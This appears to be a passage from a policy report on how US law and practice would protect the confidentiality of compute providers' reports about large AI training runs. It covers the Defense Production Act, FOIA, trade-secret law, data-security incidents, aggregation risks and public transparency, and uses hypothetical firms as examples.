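- **Carelessness is not a crime.** The penalty of up to $10,000 or a year in prison applies only to wilful disclosure. It is also no higher than the penalty for a company that refuses to answer.
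- **"Confidential" does not mean classified.** BIS made this distinction itself in 2015. Staff do not need a security clearance to read the answers, and the clause does not require a secure network.
- **The text does not mention other agencies.** Until 1992, a separate paragraph on old price-control data barred disclosure "to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress deleted that paragraph, and a lawyer could argue that the remaining words allow agencies to share.

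It would be normal for BIS to share the reports with other agencies, since it often carries out surveys at the request of the armed forces or other departments. The Paperwork Reduction Act helps protect shared data, because officials who receive it from another agency face the same penalties for disclosing it as that agency's own officials.

The Defense Production Act also needs regular renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* says that most of the existing Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026 and that a bill would extend them for five years. They seem to have survived in some form, since CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported in October that the administration planned to use the Act to increase fuel production. A permanent reporting duty would need a confidentiality clause that doesn't depend on renewal.

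Section 705(d) protects only information that the government obtains under section 705. The January 2024 proposal would have required reports under the emergency-powers law instead, so their confidentiality would have depended on more general protections.

### Trade secrets and freedom of information

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. An offender can receive a fine and up to a year in prison, and must lose their job. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that companies cannot sue under the Act but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information. Such a review helps when an agency announces a release in advance, but is of little use after a leak.

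The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records. Its Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. For decades, most courts applied this exemption to compulsory reports only if disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future.

The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each shop in the country received in food stamps. The Court ruled that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. It did not decide whether the promise is always necessary.

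A report on Larkspur would probably pass this test, because developers rarely publish their training dates or the number of chips they rent. The agency should still promise on the form to keep the report confidential. The agency could not withhold facts that a company had already made public, such as Anthropic's rental of all of Colossus 1.

Since a 2016 amendment to the Freedom of Information Act, agencies may use an exemption only if they can foresee harm from disclosure or if another law forbids disclosure. Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act is such a law, so survey answers should stay confidential. Under a new statute without a similar clause, the protection might weaken once the model is on the market, because disclosing an old training date would hardly harm anyone.

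Before releasing business information, an agency normally has to notify the company that submitted it, which here would be the provider, and give it a chance to object. A new law should give the customer the same right to object.

### Laws that protect reports better

Congress has written stronger rules for other sensitive reports. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks to the government. The reports are exempt from federal and state freedom-of-information laws, and courts cannot admit them as evidence. Agencies generally may not penalise a company based solely on its report.

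Most of this would suit provider reports, but the limit on penalties would go too far. Officials need to be able to use Northfield's report if it proves that Larkspur lied about the size of its run. A better rule would allow the reports as evidence in cases about AI reporting and safety, but not in unrelated cases such as tax or antitrust. BIS already makes a similar promise when it tells companies that their survey answers will not affect their eligibility for government funding.

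A 2002 law on critical infrastructure also offers strong secrecy, but only for information that companies submit voluntarily, so it would not cover compulsory reports from compute providers.

The chemical weapons treaty is a better model for penalties. Under the American law that implements it, current and former officials who wilfully disclose protected information face up to five years in prison. BIS, which helps enforce the treaty, has rules for marking confidential documents and any new documents that the government bases on them. Marking these new documents would be useful for provider reports too, because an internal briefing about a training run can reveal as much as the report itself.

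In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. They may request only strictly necessary data, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data when they no longer need them. The American clauses contain no comparable duty to delete. However, the EU's general rules on access to documents allow the release of commercial information for an overriding public interest, an exception that Exemption 4 lacks.

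### Would the data be safe in practice?

In its September 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" but wanted companies to send their quarterly notices to an ordinary email address. Companies would then have filed detailed answers by whatever method BIS prescribed, which could have been more secure, but the first email would already have identified a planned training run. BIS asked the public how to collect and store the data but never settled the question.

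Email was a poor choice for the Commerce Department because foreign hackers had read its email a year earlier. In May 2023, hackers linked to China broke into government email accounts, including that of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department was restricting exports of AI chips to China. They used a stolen Microsoft key to forge credentials that gave them access to the accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the attack.

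Microsoft is also a compute provider. If Google had emailed BIS a notice about a large cluster, the notice might have ended up on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft would have had no right to read it, but a single failure at Microsoft could have exposed every company's notices at once.

A special website for filing reports would not keep them confidential by itself, because a filing system that holds financial news before it is public attracts thieves. In 2016, hackers broke into EDGAR, the Securities and Exchange Commission's system for company filings. They found unpublished financial results in test filings, and traders used these to make at least $4.1 million. The Commission discovered the intrusion that year but did not realise until August 2017 that it might have led to illegal trading.

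The small number of reports makes them easier to protect. The government could keep a few dozen one-page reports a year, with their updates, on a computer with no internet connection. Providers could encrypt each report so that only that computer could decrypt it, or deliver it by hand if a training run were especially sensitive. FinCEN cannot isolate its millions of bank reports this way because thousands of investigators need to search them.

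### Six safeguards and what they cost

The table applies the main safeguards to Northfield's report.

| Safeguard | How it would work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collect less | Northfield leaves out the model's data, methods and security arrangements | Officials have to ask if they need more |
| Separate names from figures | One file holds the chips and dates under a random code, and another links the code to Larkspur and the site | Slower answers in an emergency |
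| Restrict and log access | About ten officials can open the full report, and the system records each time they do | Fewer people can spot a mistake |
| Set deletion dates | BIS deletes the site and contacts two years after the model's release | Less evidence for later investigations |
| Publish only totals | The public sees yearly figures for all companies together | Little detail for researchers |
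| Penalise disclosure | Prison for wilful leaks, and discipline for carelessness | Officials may become afraid to share useful warnings |

Separating names from figures offers limited protection because so few companies train at this scale. Anyone who saw that a customer had 40,000 new chips in one cluster could probably guess the customer from satellite images and press reports. Separation would still help against casual leaks. For example, CAISI's testers could learn that a large language model will be ready in early June without learning where it is.

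The run reference in the sample report, "LARK-07", is a mistake of this kind because it contains part of the developer's name and suggests that this is the developer's seventh run. A random code from the agency would link reports from different providers just as well.

A published total can also reveal what a single company reported. Suppose that three developers report runs in the first half of 2027, and BIS publishes a total of 10.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A developer that used 6 × 10²⁶ can subtract its own share to learn that the other two used 4.2 × 10²⁶. If it also knows that one of them used 1.5 × 10²⁶, it can work out that the third used 2.7 × 10²⁶. Statistical agencies avoid this by withholding a total when too few companies contribute to it or when one company accounts for too much of it. BIS could publish only rounded yearly totals, and only when at least five companies have reported.

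BIS has a precedent for publishing totals from confidential reports. It collects reports from defence companies on side deals they make with foreign buyers of weapons. Under the *Confidentiality* section of the Code of Federal Regulations that covers these reports, BIS cannot disclose a company's report without written permission, but it can use combined data in its summary to Congress.

Federal agencies cannot destroy records at will, so the National Archives would have to approve a schedule for deleting the reports. The schedule should keep reports on abandoned runs longer, in case training resumes.

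### What the provider tells its customer, and what it learns

Cloud contracts commonly require the provider to keep customer information confidential but allow disclosures that the law requires. This exception covers compulsory reports but may not cover voluntary ones, which could also violate the Stored Communications Act's limits on giving customer records to the government. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that a provider is not liable for filing a report in good faith.

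Companies care about such protection. According to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026), banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend until 2035 their liability protections for sharing information about cyber threats. A stopgap measure keeps those protections in force only until 11 December 2026.

A provider should normally give its customer a copy of the report. The duty to report depends on the size of the run, so a report doesn't imply wrongdoing, and the customer may notice if the provider has miscounted the chips. Similarly, American banks can tell a customer about a report on a large cash transaction, but it is illegal for them to disclose a suspicious activity report. If a provider suspects that a customer is a front for a foreign military, it should send a separate report without telling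 the customer, who could respond by moving its model elsewhere.

A reporting duty could also give a provider new information about a competitor. Google knows how many of its chips Anthropic rents, but it may not know which job is training Anthropic's next model or when that training should end. If the report required those details, Google would have a reason to ask Anthropic for them. Questions from officials can reveal just as much. If BIS asked Google whether a run was continuing at Amazon, Google would learn that Anthropic had split the run between the two providers.

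Heim and colleagues expected oversight rules to have a limited effect on competition, because the rules would cover only providers of large-scale AI infrastructure and customers with very expensive jobs. This suggests little harm to the wider cloud market, but it is less reassuring for AI developers, because several of the few companies covered compete directly with each other.

The simplest solution is for each company to report only what it already knows. Northfield, the provider, would report the chips, the site and the dates of access, while Larkspur, its customer, would send the purpose and expected end of training straight to the agency. Providers could also keep their reporting staff separate from their own AI teams. Customers would have trouble checking that separation, so the law should forbid providers to use the information for anything except reporting and let customers sue if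 they do.

### What Congress and the public need to see

Secrecy also protects officials from criticism. A recent example is the US government's voluntary scheme for testing AI models before release, which it finished in August 2026. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, leaving policymakers, researchers and allies to guess how it worked. In June, officials had also told CAISI to pause publishing reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarised.

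The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the value of the records was "measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the review. The government handed over 132 pages that month, but Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the scheme only "very partly".

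On 30 October the government refused to release the rest, despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a small news site's account of the government's letter, lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, including the seven-page text of the scheme.

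Part of the refusal relied on Exemption 1, which covers only properly classified information. But an official had told reporters in August that the scheme itself was unclassified. The Next Web quoted the official as saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". The two positions may be compatible, because an agency can classify a document after someone requests it, under extra conditions. No court appears to have ruled on the refusal.

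The government also withheld 28 messages about which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release, arguing that the lists came from AI companies' confidential customer lists. If officials delayed a model partly because of Northfield's report, they might likewise refuse to explain the decision on the grounds that the report contained business secrets. They should therefore record the decision and its legal basis in a separate document that they can publish.

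One critic told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the preview largely left out developers of open models. Only companies that know the rules can plan their releases around them.

Companies cannot comply with a threshold they do not know, so the rule, the form and the deadlines would all have to be public. This should make a reporting duty for compute providers easier to explain in public. Outsiders could not see whether the reports were accurate or whether anyone used them. They still can't judge this for BIS's January 2024 survey.

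The agency could publish some of the missing information each year without identifying a customer:

- how many reports it received, and how many were late or needed major corrections
- how long before the end of training the typical report arrived
- how often it shared reports with other agencies, and for what purpose
- how many model tests or security warnings followed from a report
- any security breach, once the affected companies knew about it.

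An independent auditor should be able to read the original reports. The Government Accountability Office, for example, audited bank reports and published its criticisms without naming any bank customers. Congressional committees could receive confidential briefings on individual training runs, although each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

Some details could eventually become public. Two years after a model's release, its training dates and approximate compute would be of little use to a rival, but researchers could still use them to check whether the government had enough warning. The agency could publish them then unless the developer showed that publication would still cause it harm. The agency could keep the training site secret for as long as the developer stored valuable weights there.
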